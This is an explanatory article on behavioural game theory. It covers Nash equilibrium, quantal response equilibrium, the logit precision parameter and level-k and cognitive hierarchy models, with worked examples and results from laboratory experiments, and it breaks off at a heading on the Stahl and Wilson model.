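# Quantal Level-k Models and the Precision Parameter: Bounded Rationality in Games

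## Games, best responses and how people actually play

Quantal level-k models are statistical models of how people choose when the outcome also depends on other people's choices. They assume that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do, and that they choose better options more often than worse ones without reliably choosing the best. A number called the precision, usually written λ (lambda), sets how closely choices follow payoffs. When λ is zero, a person chooses at random, and as it grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed the original model in 1994, and the computer scientists Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) named it quantal level-k in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*.

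Researchers use these models mostly to explain behavior in laboratory experiments, where people play simple games for money and often depart from what standard game theory predicts. The central concept of that theory is the Nash equilibrium, and the models are easiest to understand as modifications of it.

### Payoff tables and best responses

A game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's reward depends on everyone's actions. In a simultaneous-move game, each player chooses without seeing the others' choices. The reward, or payoff, is a number, usually an amount of money in experiments. A game between two players with a few actions each can be written as a table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

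| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In this game the row player chooses U (up) or D (down) and the column player chooses L (left) or R (right). The row player earns a positive payoff only in UL and DR, and earns nine times as much in UL as in DR. The column player earns 1 in UR and DL and nothing in the other two cells. Laboratory subjects played this game in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999).

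Neither player knows what the other will do, so each has to weigh the possibilities. An expected payoff is the average of an action's payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the probability the player attaches to it. Write q for the probability that the column player chooses L. Then the row player's expected payoffs are

- for U: 9 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 9q
- for D: 0 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − q

A player's best response to a belief about the other player is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. If the row player thinks L and R are equally likely, the best response is U, which has an expected payoff of 4.5, compared with 0.5 for D. If the row player thinks L has only a 5% chance, the best response is D, which has an expected payoff of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for U. U is the best response when q, the probability the row player assigns to L, is above 0.1, and D is the best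 response when q is below 0.1. At exactly 0.1, the two actions are equally good.

A player may also choose an action at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a pure strategy assigns probability 1 to a single action. When many people play the same role in an experiment, the probabilities can also represent the share of them who choose each action, even if no individual chooses at random.

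### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

No cell of the table above passes this test. From UL, the column player would rather move to R, which raises the column payoff from 0 to 1. From UR, the row player would rather move to D, from DR the column player would rather move to L, and from DL the row player would rather move to U, which leads back to UL. The test also fails if one player makes a fixed choice while the other randomises. If the row player always chose U, the column player's only best response would be R, and then U would no longer be a best response. The same happens with any other fixed choice.

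So in equilibrium both players must randomise, and a player will do that only if both actions give the same expected payoff. For the row player this requires 9q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/10. For the column player, let p be the probability that the row player chooses U. Then L has expected payoff 1 − p and R has expected payoff p, which are equal only at p = 1/2. In the game's only equilibrium, therefore, the row player chooses U with probability 1/2 and the column player chooses L with probability 1/10.

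In this equilibrium, the row player chooses U and D equally often, even though U can pay 9 and D at most 1. Each player's probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent, so the row player's mix depends only on the column player's payoffs. If the prize were any positive number x instead of 9, the equilibrium chance of L would be 1/(1 + x), but the chance of U would still be one half. Most people would expect a larger prize on U to make row players choose it more often.

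### Initial play

Experiments can test whether people behave like this, and the answer depends a good deal on whether they have played before. Initial play means the choices people make in a game they play only once, with no feedback and no chance to learn.

The case for studying one-shot games separately from repeated ones goes back to the first experiments. In 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, at the RAND Corporation, had the same two players repeat one game a hundred times. In any single round each player did better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other did, but the players cooperated a fair amount. John Nash, whose equilibrium the experiment was meant to test, objected that the hundred rounds were one large game with many moves. Players who will meet again have reasons to cooperate that the payoff table for a single round doesn't include.

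Matching people with a new partner each round removes those reasons, but players can still learn. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, distinguish two ways players might reach equilibrium, by learning from experience with similar games or by reasoning. After enough rounds, a group can settle into equilibrium without anyone reasoning about it, so only first responses show players' reasoning clearly. First responses also matter because some real games, such as a large auction of radio spectrum, have no close precedent. In games with several equilibria, early choices can also determine which one a group reaches.

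A drawback of studying initial play is that newcomers may be confused. Experimenters try to limit this with simple games, careful instructions and practice on other games, but they cannot rule it out, so a model fitted to initial play will partly reflect that confusion.

### How far behaviour departs from equilibrium

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) ran a series of games that subjects played only once. In one version of each game, people behaved much as equilibrium predicts. When Goeree and Holt changed the payoffs, behavior no longer matched the equilibrium prediction.

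One of these games is closely related to the one above. Subtracting 40 cents from every payoff and dividing by 40 leaves the best responses unchanged and gives the same table with a 7 in place of the 9. In equilibrium, row players still choose the top row half the time, but in the experiment 96% of them chose it. When Goeree and Holt cut the large payoff from $3.20 to 44 cents, just above the 40 cents that the top row paid otherwise, the share fell to 8%. Row players divided about evenly only when the payoffs were symmetric, with 48% choosing the top row. Column players came much closer to the prediction. With the $3.20 payoff, 84% of them chose the right-hand column, against an equilibrium value of 87.5%.

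The traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, shows a larger gap, even though its equilibrium involves no randomising. An airline loses two identical antiques and asks their owners to claim compensation separately. Both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the airline also takes an amount R from the person who claimed more and gives it to the person who claimed less. In Goeree and Holt's version, the claims were whole numbers of cents from 180 to 300.

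Suppose both travellers claim 300. Either could claim 299 instead and receive 299 + R, which is better than 300 as long as R is more than 1. A claim of 300 is never a best response, whatever one believes about the other traveller. Once 300 is ruled out, 299 is never a best response either, and repeating the argument rules out every claim except 180 after 120 steps. So 180 is the unique equilibrium for any R greater than 1.

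Subjects' claims depended heavily on the size of the penalty, R. Fifty people played the game once with R = 180 and once with R = 5. They played other games in between, and the order alternated across sessions. With the large penalty, close to 80% chose the equilibrium claim, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, roughly the same proportion made the highest possible claim, and the average was 280.

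With R = 5, the high claims look less foolish because they cost little against other high claims. A person who claims 300 against another claim of 300 gets 300 cents, which is 4 cents less than the best response, 299, would have earned. The equilibrium claim of 180 would have earned only 185. With R = 180, however, a claim of 180 against 300 earns 360 cents, while a claim of 300 against 180 earns nothing.

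Inexperience does not fully explain these departures from equilibrium. Goeree and Holt also report an earlier experiment with claims from 80 to 200, in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. With R = 5, the average claim rose from about 180 to 196 over the first five rounds, then stayed near 190. With R = 80, it ended at 81, just above the equilibrium of 80. Learning does not always lead to equilibrium, at least not in the time an experiment allows.

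A recent version of the game falls between these extremes. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, let 108 people claim from 4 to 8 units, with a penalty of 1. When both travellers chose simultaneously, the average claim was 5.94, about halfway up the range, and 26% of people made the equilibrium claim of 4. Goeree and Holt's averages were 18% of the way up their range with the large penalty and 83% with the small one. The stakes and subjects differed, so the comparison is loose, but the order is what we would expect if people respond to the cost of being the higher claimant.

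Goeree and Holt picked their games to make a point. In games not picked for that purpose, equilibrium predicts play somewhat better than chance. Fudenberg and Liang (2017), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, used equilibrium to guess the most common action in 86 laboratory games with three actions per player. They were right 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices, made without feedback, in 2,416 computer-generated two-by-two games. Nash equilibrium scored 24% on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a neural network trained on the choices scores 100%.

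### Why a prediction of zero cannot be scored

Counting correct guesses is a crude test because it ignores everybody who did not choose the most common action. Researchers who want to predict the whole spread of choices instead use the likelihood, which is the probability a theory gives to the choices people actually made. If the choices are independent, the likelihood is the product of their probabilities. Suppose four column players in the game at the start choose R, R, L and R. Equilibrium gives R a probability of 0.9 and L a probability of 0.1, so its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.073. A rival theory that gave R a probability of 0.75 and L a probability of 0.25 would have a likelihood of about 0.105, so it would fit these few data better.

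This works because equilibrium gives both L and R some chance. In the traveller's dilemma, though, it gives the claim of 180 a probability of 1 and every other claim a probability of 0. If even one person claims 181, the product contains a zero, so the likelihood of the entire data set is zero. A theory that is right about 999 people in a thousand therefore gets the same score as one that is wrong about all of them. The same problem arises in 82% of the games that Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled from ten earlier studies, where every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person had chosen.

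They avoided this problem by assuming that each player, with some fixed probability, ignores the game and picks an action at random. That makes it possible to score equilibrium predictions, but it treats all mistakes as equally likely. In the traveller's dilemma, a mistaken claim of 181 would be as likely as one of 300, and the pattern of mistakes would be the same whether the penalty was 5 cents or 180. Neither prediction is close to the data. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, call for a theory that gives every outcome some probability, however small, and responds to differences in payoff.

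### The two assumptions

Goeree and Holt trace Nash equilibrium to two assumptions, that players maximise their expected payoff without error and that their beliefs about each other are correct. A theory of how people actually play has to drop at least one of these, and in the traveller's dilemma dropping either one helps explain the choices people make.

The first assumption to relax is perfect maximisation. If people make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose little by them, many claims will be too high when the penalty is small. Others who expect this have good reason to claim more themselves, which further reduces the loss from a high claim. Goeree and Holt describe a snowball effect, in which a modest amount of noise moves behaviour far from equilibrium.

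Players can also maximise without holding correct beliefs. A traveller with no theory of the other person might treat every claim from 180 to 300 as equally likely. The best response to that belief is 180 when R = 180, and 290 or 291 when R = 5. In the R = 5 case, a second traveller who expects a claim of 290 will claim 289, and a third who expects 289 will claim 288. Reaching 180 this way would take over a hundred further steps, and Crawford and colleagues find that people meeting a game for the first time tend to avoid such long chains of reasoning.

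Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, relaxes the assumption that players always choose a best response. Their choices are noisy, but their beliefs remain correct. Level-k models relax the assumption of correct beliefs by having players reason a limited number of steps, starting from a level at which players don't think about each other at all. Quantal level-k models combine noisy choices with this limited reasoning.

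## The quantal response rule and what the precision does

Psychologists studied noisy choice long before economists applied it to games. In their experiments, a person saw two lights or heard two sounds and had to report which was stronger. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) write in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that people usually made few errors when one signal was much stronger and came close to guessing when the two were nearly equal. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the rule that the probability of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the summed intensities of all the options.

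Economists use expected payoffs in place of brightness or loudness. A quantal response rule gives every action some probability, and gives more to actions with higher expected payoffs. "Quantal" means only that people choose from a set of separate options.

### From Luce's ratio to the logit rule

In the game with the prize of 9 in UL, U has an expected payoff of 4.5 and D has one of 0.5 if the column player picks L and R equally often. Luce's rule then gives U a probability of 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5), or 90%.

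Goeree and colleagues point out two drawbacks of the rule. It breaks down when payoffs are negative, because the ratio may no longer be a probability. Its predictions also change when every payoff rises by the same amount, even though this leaves every best response and Nash equilibrium unchanged. For example, if the experimenter pays everybody an extra 10 regardless of what they choose, the expected payoffs become 14.5 and 10.5, and the predicted share of U falls from 90% to 58%.

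Exponentials remove both problems. The number exp(x), which is e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, is positive for every x, and exp(x + c) equals exp(x) × exp(c), so adding a constant to a payoff multiplies its exponential by a constant. Replacing each payoff in Luce's ratio by the exponential of λ times that payoff gives the logit rule:

P(U) = exp(4.5λ) / [exp(4.5λ) + exp(0.5λ)]

An extra 10 for everybody now multiplies all three terms by exp(10λ), which cancels. Dividing top and bottom by exp(4.5λ) leaves a formula that contains only the difference between the two payoffs:

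P(U) = 1 / [1 + exp(−4λ)]

| λ | Probability of U | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

With more than two actions, the probability of choosing an action is exp(λ × its expected payoff) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the actions. The odds of choosing one action over another are exp(λ × the difference in their expected payoffs). At λ = 0.5, each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the better action by about 1.65.

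Multiplying the payoffs does change the predictions. If every payoff doubles, U is worth 8 more than D, and the effect on choices is the same as doubling λ. This is because λ is measured in inverse utility, as Bland and Turocy (2024) note in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*. A precision of 0.5 with payoffs in dollars is the same as 0.005 with payoffs in cents, so readers can't judge how noisy the choices were from a value of λ without its unit. A later section looks at the evidence on whether real choices become less noisy in this way when the stakes rise. An alternative rule raises each payoff to the power λ and then takes Luce's ratio. It depends on the ratios of payoffs, so doubling all of them has no effect, but adding a constant to them changes the predictions.

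### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Wright and Leyton-Brown added random mistakes to equilibrium at a uniform error rate, which ignores how much payoff a mistake loses. McKelvey and Palfrey used errors of this kind in 1992, three years before they published quantal response equilibrium.

A uniform error rate and the logit rule can make the same prediction in one game and very different predictions in another. Suppose a player picks at random 24% of the time and otherwise chooses the better action. Against a uniformly random opponent in the game above, this player chooses D 12% of the time, as does a logit player with λ = 0.5. Now suppose only the prize in UL changes.

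| Prize in UL | Expected payoff lost by choosing D | Chance of D, logit with λ = 0.5 | Chance of D, uniform error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 45% | 12% |
| 9 | 4 | 12% | 12% |
| 21 | 10 | 0.7% | 12% |

The logit player chooses almost 50-50 when little is at stake and hardly ever errs when a mistake would lower its payoff by 10. This pattern is usually called cost-proportional errors, though the relation isn't literally proportional. From the second row to the third, the payoff loss from a mistake becomes two and a half times as large, and the probability of the mistake falls about eighteenfold.

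### Payoffs the researcher cannot see

Economists derive the logit rule in several ways from assumptions about the person choosing. The oldest derivation in this literature starts from hidden payoffs.

Suppose the row player compares 4.5 + ε₁/λ with 0.5 + ε₂/λ instead of comparing 4.5 with 0.5, where ε₁ and ε₂ are random shocks that the player feels but the researcher cannot observe. The player always picks the action with the larger total, and so chooses U whenever ε₂ is less than ε₁ + 4λ. To the researcher, this choice looks random. The probability of U depends on how the shocks are distributed. Normally distributed shocks lead to the probit rule, which is another S-shaped curve. If the shocks are independent and each has an extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x)), the result is exactly the logit rule.

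For a fixed ε₁, let t = exp(−ε₁) and k = exp(−4λ). The probability that ε₂ is less than ε₁ + 4λ is then exp(−tk). When ε₁ has an extreme-value distribution, t has an exponential distribution with density exp(−t). Averaging exp(−tk) over that density means integrating exp(−t(1 + k)) from zero to infinity, which gives 1/(1 + k), the logit formula.

Here a higher λ means that the hidden part of the payoff is smaller relative to the visible part. Each shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ in units of payoff, so with λ = 0.5 the standard deviation is about 2.6, compared with a visible difference of 4 in the game.

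### Randomness with a price

The same formula describes a player who has no hidden payoffs but for whom choosing carefully takes effort. Entropy is a standard measure of how random a choice is. If the player chooses U with probability p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when the choice is certain and highest, at about 0.69, when p = 1/2.

Suppose the player chooses p to maximise expected payoff plus entropy divided by λ. Shifting a little probability from D to U raises the expected payoff at a rate of 4 and lowers the entropy term at a rate of ln[p/(1 − p)]/λ. The player stops shifting when the two rates are equal, so ln[p/(1 − p)] = 4λ. Solving for p gives the logit rule again.

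One can read the entropy term as a taste for variety or as a control cost, meaning the effort of departing from a coin toss. At λ = 0.5, the coin toss earns 2.5 with no control cost. Choosing U every time earns 4.5, but subtracting a control cost of 1.39 leaves 3.11. The logit rule chooses U 88% of the time and earns 4.02, with a control cost of 0.66. This leaves 3.37, the highest net payoff this player can get.

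Bland and Turocy prove the closely related result that, of all mixtures earning at least a given expected payoff, the logit mixture has the highest entropy. This result doesn't assume that players like randomness. The precision is then the shadow price of the payoff requirement, which is the amount of entropy lost for one more unit of expected payoff.

A third route, rational inattention, assumes that the player does not know the payoffs and that learning about them is costly. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that such a player follows a logit-like rule if the cost of information is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy. Their formula generally weights each action by the probability that the player chooses it, averaged over the possible payoffs. The weights drop out, leaving the ordinary logit rule, when the actions look alike to the player before any learning.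 That is a strong condition for a game in which the player can see that one row contains a 9.

### The same probabilities with different meanings

All these derivations can produce a player who chooses U 88% of the time at λ = 0.5, but what the other 12% represents depends on the derivation. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, distinguish between models in which people choose optimally but have varying utilities and models in which utility is fixed but people respond to it unreliably. They illustrate the former with a vaccination game in which the shocks are health conditions that each person knows about and the policymaker doesn't, so somebody who goes against the average payoffs hasn't made a mistake.

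A low λ can mean that people differ in ways the payoff table omits, that choosing carefully takes effort, or that information is hard to acquire. These explanations predict identical choice frequencies, so a single set of frequencies can't separate them. If the cause is hidden differences, a more uniform group of subjects would raise λ. If it is the effort of choosing, extra time or a clearer display should raise it. Repeating the same choice would also help to tell the causes apart, since a misperception can vanish on the next trial while risk aversion will probably persist.

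The interpretation also limits how a theorist can extend the model. In some theories, choices become noisier with each further step of reasoning about other people. Liu and Maccheroni argue that this makes sense only if the noise is error. Thinking harder about a known distribution of health conditions would not widen it.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In the examples so far, the row player's opponent chose at random. In a real game, the column player responds too, so each player's probabilities depend on the other's. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point, meaning a set of probabilities that the players reproduce when they all respond quantally to it.

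For the running game, write p for the probability of U and q for the probability of L. The row player gains 10q − 1 by choosing U instead of D, and the column player gains 1 − 2p by choosing L instead of R. A logit QRE is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations at once:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1))]

q = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))]

There is no neat formula for the solution, but a computer finds it easily.

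| λ | Probability of U | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.10 |

As the precision λ increases, the share of row players choosing U rises and then falls. At low precision, row players respond to the large prize because the difference in their payoffs is large, while column players barely react because they have little at stake. As λ grows further, column players move towards R, which makes the prize harder to win. U's payoff advantage shrinks, and its share falls back towards one half. U remains the more common choice at any finite precision above zero.

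In Goeree and Holt's version of this game, 96% of row players chose the top row. If both players share the same λ, the logit equations give that row a probability of at most about 85%, whatever the value of λ. This form of QRE predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size.

Every finite game has at least one QRE. Because the logit rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it maps some set of choice probabilities to itself. As λ goes to infinity, any convergent sequence of logit equilibria approaches a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that in almost all games, a continuous path of logit equilibria leads from uniform play at λ = 0 to a single Nash equilibrium. Logit QRE can therefore be used to choose among several Nash equilibria.

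A game can have more than one QRE at a given λ. In a game from Goeree and colleagues, two players each choose high or low effort. High effort gains a player 0.6 if the other also chooses it and loses 0.4 otherwise. At λ = 2 this game has one symmetric logit equilibrium, where each player chooses high effort about 60% of the time. At λ = 10 it has three, with high effort at about 2%, 33% and 99.7%. The middle one is unstable, because a population that starts slightly above or below it drifts further away.

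The definition's most demanding requirement is that beliefs are correct. Liu and Maccheroni asked what would follow if players only maximised, knew the distribution of everyone's shocks, and had common knowledge of all this. In their vaccination game, with λ = 0.5, repeated reasoning from these assumptions leads only to the QRE. In the running game, with λ = 5, the same reasoning rules out almost nothing, so players new to that game could be fully rational in this sense and still be far from equilibrium.

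### Can quantal response equilibrium be wrong?

By the mid-2000s QRE had fit data from auctions, bargaining, coordination games and the traveller's dilemma, often very closely. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how strongly this success supports QRE. They proved that if researchers may choose the distribution of the payoff shocks freely, QRE can reproduce any pattern of play in any finite game, provided every action has positive probability. The result still holds if the shocks must average zero. It also holds if they must be independent across actions or have the same distribution for each action, but not if both are required.

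Their constructions are easy to adapt to the choice between U and D against a random opponent, where U is worth 4 more. To make a player pick the worse action, D, 90% of the time, we can give U no shock and D a shock of +5 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1. D's shock averages zero, and D comes out ahead whenever its shock is +5. The shocks to U and D are independent but have different distributions.

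The same result is possible with identical distributions. Suppose U's shock is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 50, and D's shock is that number plus 5, with 50 subtracted if the sum exceeds 50. Each shock is then uniformly distributed from 0 to 50, but D's is larger by 5 in 90% of cases.

So a good fit in a single game, however many times people play it, is not by itself evidence for QRE. Any evidence comes from the extra assumptions about the shocks. Haile and colleagues wanted tests in which those assumptions were explicit and weak enough to believe, and did not present this as a refutation of QRE.

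The defenders of QRE replied that nobody uses such shocks. Empirical work on QRE almost always assumes that they are both independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and with two actions this is enough to ensure that the better one gets more than half the choices. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues went further and removed the shocks from the definition. A regular QRE is a fixed point of any response rule that satisfies four conditions:

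- **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability.
- **Continuity:** probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- **Responsiveness:** an action's probability rises when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

These conditions exclude many outcomes even without the logit formula. In the running game, suppose row players chose U less than half the time. L would then be the better action for column players, so they would choose it more than half the time. That would make U much the better action for row players, which contradicts the assumption. U must therefore have a probability of at least 0.5, and the probability of L must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. That region contains a fifth of all possible combinations of p and q. In a similar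 game that Goeree and colleagues analyse, it is a sixth. They also prove for their game that a larger prize must raise the share of U and lower the share of L. Nash equilibrium predicts no change in the share of U, so an experiment that varies the prize can distinguish the two theories.

Haile and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that the shocks are i.i.d. Larger payoffs may come with larger shocks, and similar actions may have similar shocks. The assumption also has awkward consequences. If the experimenter offers D twice, under two names, the logit rule with λ = 0.5 lowers the probability of U from 88% to 79%, although the player's real options haven't changed. Even the full logit model sometimes restricts behaviour very little. In one three-action game from the 1995 paper, once λ passes a threshold, players almost never choose one action, and the other two can split the remaining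 probability in nearly any way, as long as a particular one of them is more likely.

Monotonicity can also fail under shocks that don't look contrived. Goeree and colleagues consider three actions with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and independent, normally distributed shocks, where the worst action's shock has by far the largest variance. The worst action will quite often get a shock large enough for it to be chosen over the best one, while the middle action is hardly ever chosen. They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

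The dispute leaves QRE testable, but only together with other assumptions. If a logit QRE with one λ fails, the cause may be the logit form, the shared precision, the assumption that money equals utility, or the equilibrium assumption itself. A test of the general idea has to rely on as few of these assumptions as possible.

### A test that does not assume the logit shape

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, built such a test by following one of Haile and colleagues' suggestions and comparing the same people across several games. Their main assumption is that the shocks have the same distribution in every game, though that distribution can have almost any shape.

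The logic resembles the cost-of-control derivation. Any choice rule that comes from payoff shocks can also be written as maximising expected payoff minus some cost that depends only on the choice probabilities. If the shocks have the same distribution in games A and B, the cost is the same too. A player's mixture in A must then do at least as well in A as the mixture from B would, and the reverse must hold in B. Adding the two inequalities makes the costs cancel. What remains is a condition on things the experimenter can measure:

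Σ (payoff in B − payoff in A) × (probability in B − probability in A) ≥ 0

The sum runs over the player's actions, and the payoffs are expected payoffs. Roughly, probability has to move towards the actions whose payoffs have improved. With two actions per player, comparing the games in pairs gives all the conditions. With three or more actions, further conditions link three or more games in a ring. Mathematicians call the full set of conditions cyclic monotonicity.

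Melo and colleagues ran an experiment with four card games in which each player picks 1, 2 or J. In the basic version, the winner gets 30 and the loser 10, and the row player wins if the cards are 1 and 2 in either order or if both are J. The other versions change only some of the row player's payoffs, and in one of them a pair of Js pays the row player 55. In Nash equilibrium, row players choose each card a third of the time in all four games. In the experiment, they chose J 38% of the time in the basic game and 44% when a pair of Js paid 55.

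The subjects were 96 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. Each played either two of the games for 20 rounds each or four for 10 rounds each, in both roles, with a new random partner every round. Four games form 20 distinct rings of two, three or four games, and each ring gives one inequality for each of the two roles, for a total of 40.

With all the subjects pooled, the data clearly rejected QRE. The test statistic was 68.2, against a critical value of 30.0 at the 5% level. All the violations of the inequalities were for row players, whose payoffs changed between games.

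Pooling assumes that everybody's shocks have the same distribution, so Melo and colleagues also tested each person separately. The individual test requires a guess about what the person believed. When they used the subject's own play in the opposite role as the belief, the test rejected quantal response for 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5% level. When they used the opponents' actual play, it rejected quantal response for 7 subjects in the row role and 16 in the column role. Some subjects had also stated their beliefs, and when those were used, it rejected quantal response for 5 of 59 subjects in the row role and 10 of 61 in the column role. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference.

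The individual results are weaker support than they look. On average, a subject's choices violated 42% of the inequalities in the analysis that used the subject's own play, and most subjects passed because the violations were too small to be statistically significant. The simulations that showed the test to be powerful used at least 250 plays of each game, far more than any subject made. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that the individual tests no longer concern equilibrium. The tests check whether a person responds sensibly to a given belief, not whether the belief is right.

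Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, used participants' choices to estimate how much utility each sum of money brings, which Melo and colleagues had to specify. They also estimated the distribution of the errors. Participants played a matching game much like the running example, with prizes that varied from game to game. The test rejected quantal response for 70% of participants under the conventional assumptions, and for 30% when utility and the error distribution were estimated instead.

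The logit shape fit poorly. The estimated errors included more very small and very large errors, and fewer moderate ones, than the logistic curve implies. Participants also tended to choose the action at the top of the screen, a bias that is unrelated to payoffs and that i.i.d. shocks cannot produce.

In the same paper, Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated choices from a true QRE. Tests that assumed the wrong utility function or error distribution could falsely reject QRE more than 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The flexible test kept its false rejections to the intended rate. It also rejected QRE almost every time when the simulated players followed a level-k model, in which beliefs about the other player are wrong.

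## Joining noisy choice to limited steps of reasoning

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players have correct beliefs about each other's behavior, but someone playing a game for the first time can only reason about what the others might do. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. He wrote that some readers go further and try to predict what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and he believed that a few go further still.

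### Level-k

Experimenters turned the contest into a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everybody to pick zero. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report that the average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35, and that it falls towards zero when a group plays repeatedly.

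A level-k model starts with a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the other players. Modellers usually assume this player picks every action with equal probability. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In the number game, level-0 players average 50, so level-1 players pick 33, level-2 players 22 and level-3 players 15. Guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, bunched around these values, and the bunches moved as the model predicts when she changed the fraction. Noisy equilibrium play would not produce several separate bunches.

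In the running game, where the prize for the row player in UL is 9, the levels choose as follows.

| Level | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | U or D equally often | L or R equally often |
| 1 | U | L or R equally often |
| 2 | U | R |
| 3 | D | R |
| 4 | D | L |
| 5 | U | L |
| 6 | U | R |

Level-1 column players split evenly because L and R are equally good against a row player who randomises. Level-2 column players expect U and choose R. Level-3 row players expect R and stop trying for the prize. The choices then repeat every four levels instead of converging, because this game has no equilibrium in which players make fixed choices.

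To predict the choices of a whole population, we also need the share of people at each level. If 30% are level 0, 40% are level 1 and 30% are level 2, the prediction is that 85% of row players choose U and 35% of column players choose L.

### Cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in this model believes that everybody else is level 2. Camerer and colleagues found that implausible, and in their cognitive hierarchy model each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Players know the relative sizes of the lower levels but don't realise that anyone reasons as far as they do. Camerer and colleagues support this assumption with psychological evidence that people overrate their skill relative to others. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, add that if a player could work out what a more skilled player would do,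 they would generally want to do the same, and so would no longer be less skilled.

To avoid estimating a separate share for every level, Camerer and colleagues assumed that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps of reasoning. The ratio of level-k players to level-(k−1) players is τ/k, which falls as k rises, as one might expect if working memory limits reasoning. With τ = 1.5, the value they suggest as a rough guess for new games, 22% of players are level 0, 33% are level 1, 25% are level 2, 13% are level 3, and 7% are at higher levels.

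This change in beliefs stops the cycling in the running game. A level-3 row player now expects some column players to be at levels 0 and 1, where they choose L half the time, and the rest to be at level 2, where they always choose R. With τ = 1.5, the expected share of L is 34%, far above the 10% at which U stops being worthwhile. All row players from level 1 upwards choose U and all column players from level 2 upwards choose R, so overall, row players choose U 89% of the time and column players choose L 28% of the time.

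Cycling also makes level-k predict poorly in a market-entry game that Camerer and colleagues discuss, in which entering is profitable only if the number of entrants does not exceed demand. Level-1 players expect half the others to enter, so they enter when there is room for more than half. Level-2 players expect everyone else to follow that rule, so they stay out of those markets and enter the rest. Averaged over levels, predicted entry jumps when demand reaches half the number of players, whereas observed entry rises smoothly with demand.

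Players at higher levels of a cognitive hierarchy have more accurate beliefs, because the mix of opponents they consider includes more of the population. In level-k, beliefs become less accurate at higher levels, since a level-10 player expects only level-9 opponents, who are very rare. Camerer and colleagues still found that the two models fit data about equally well.

Except to break ties, only level-0 players choose randomly in either model. They give every action some probability, which avoids the zero-likelihood problem, but they make mistakes that lose a lot of payoff as often as mistakes that lose little. Camerer and colleagues considered adding noisy responses at the higher levels but judged that the gain in fit was usually too small to justify another parameter. Stahl and Wilson had already published a model with such responses.

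### The Stahl and Wilson model

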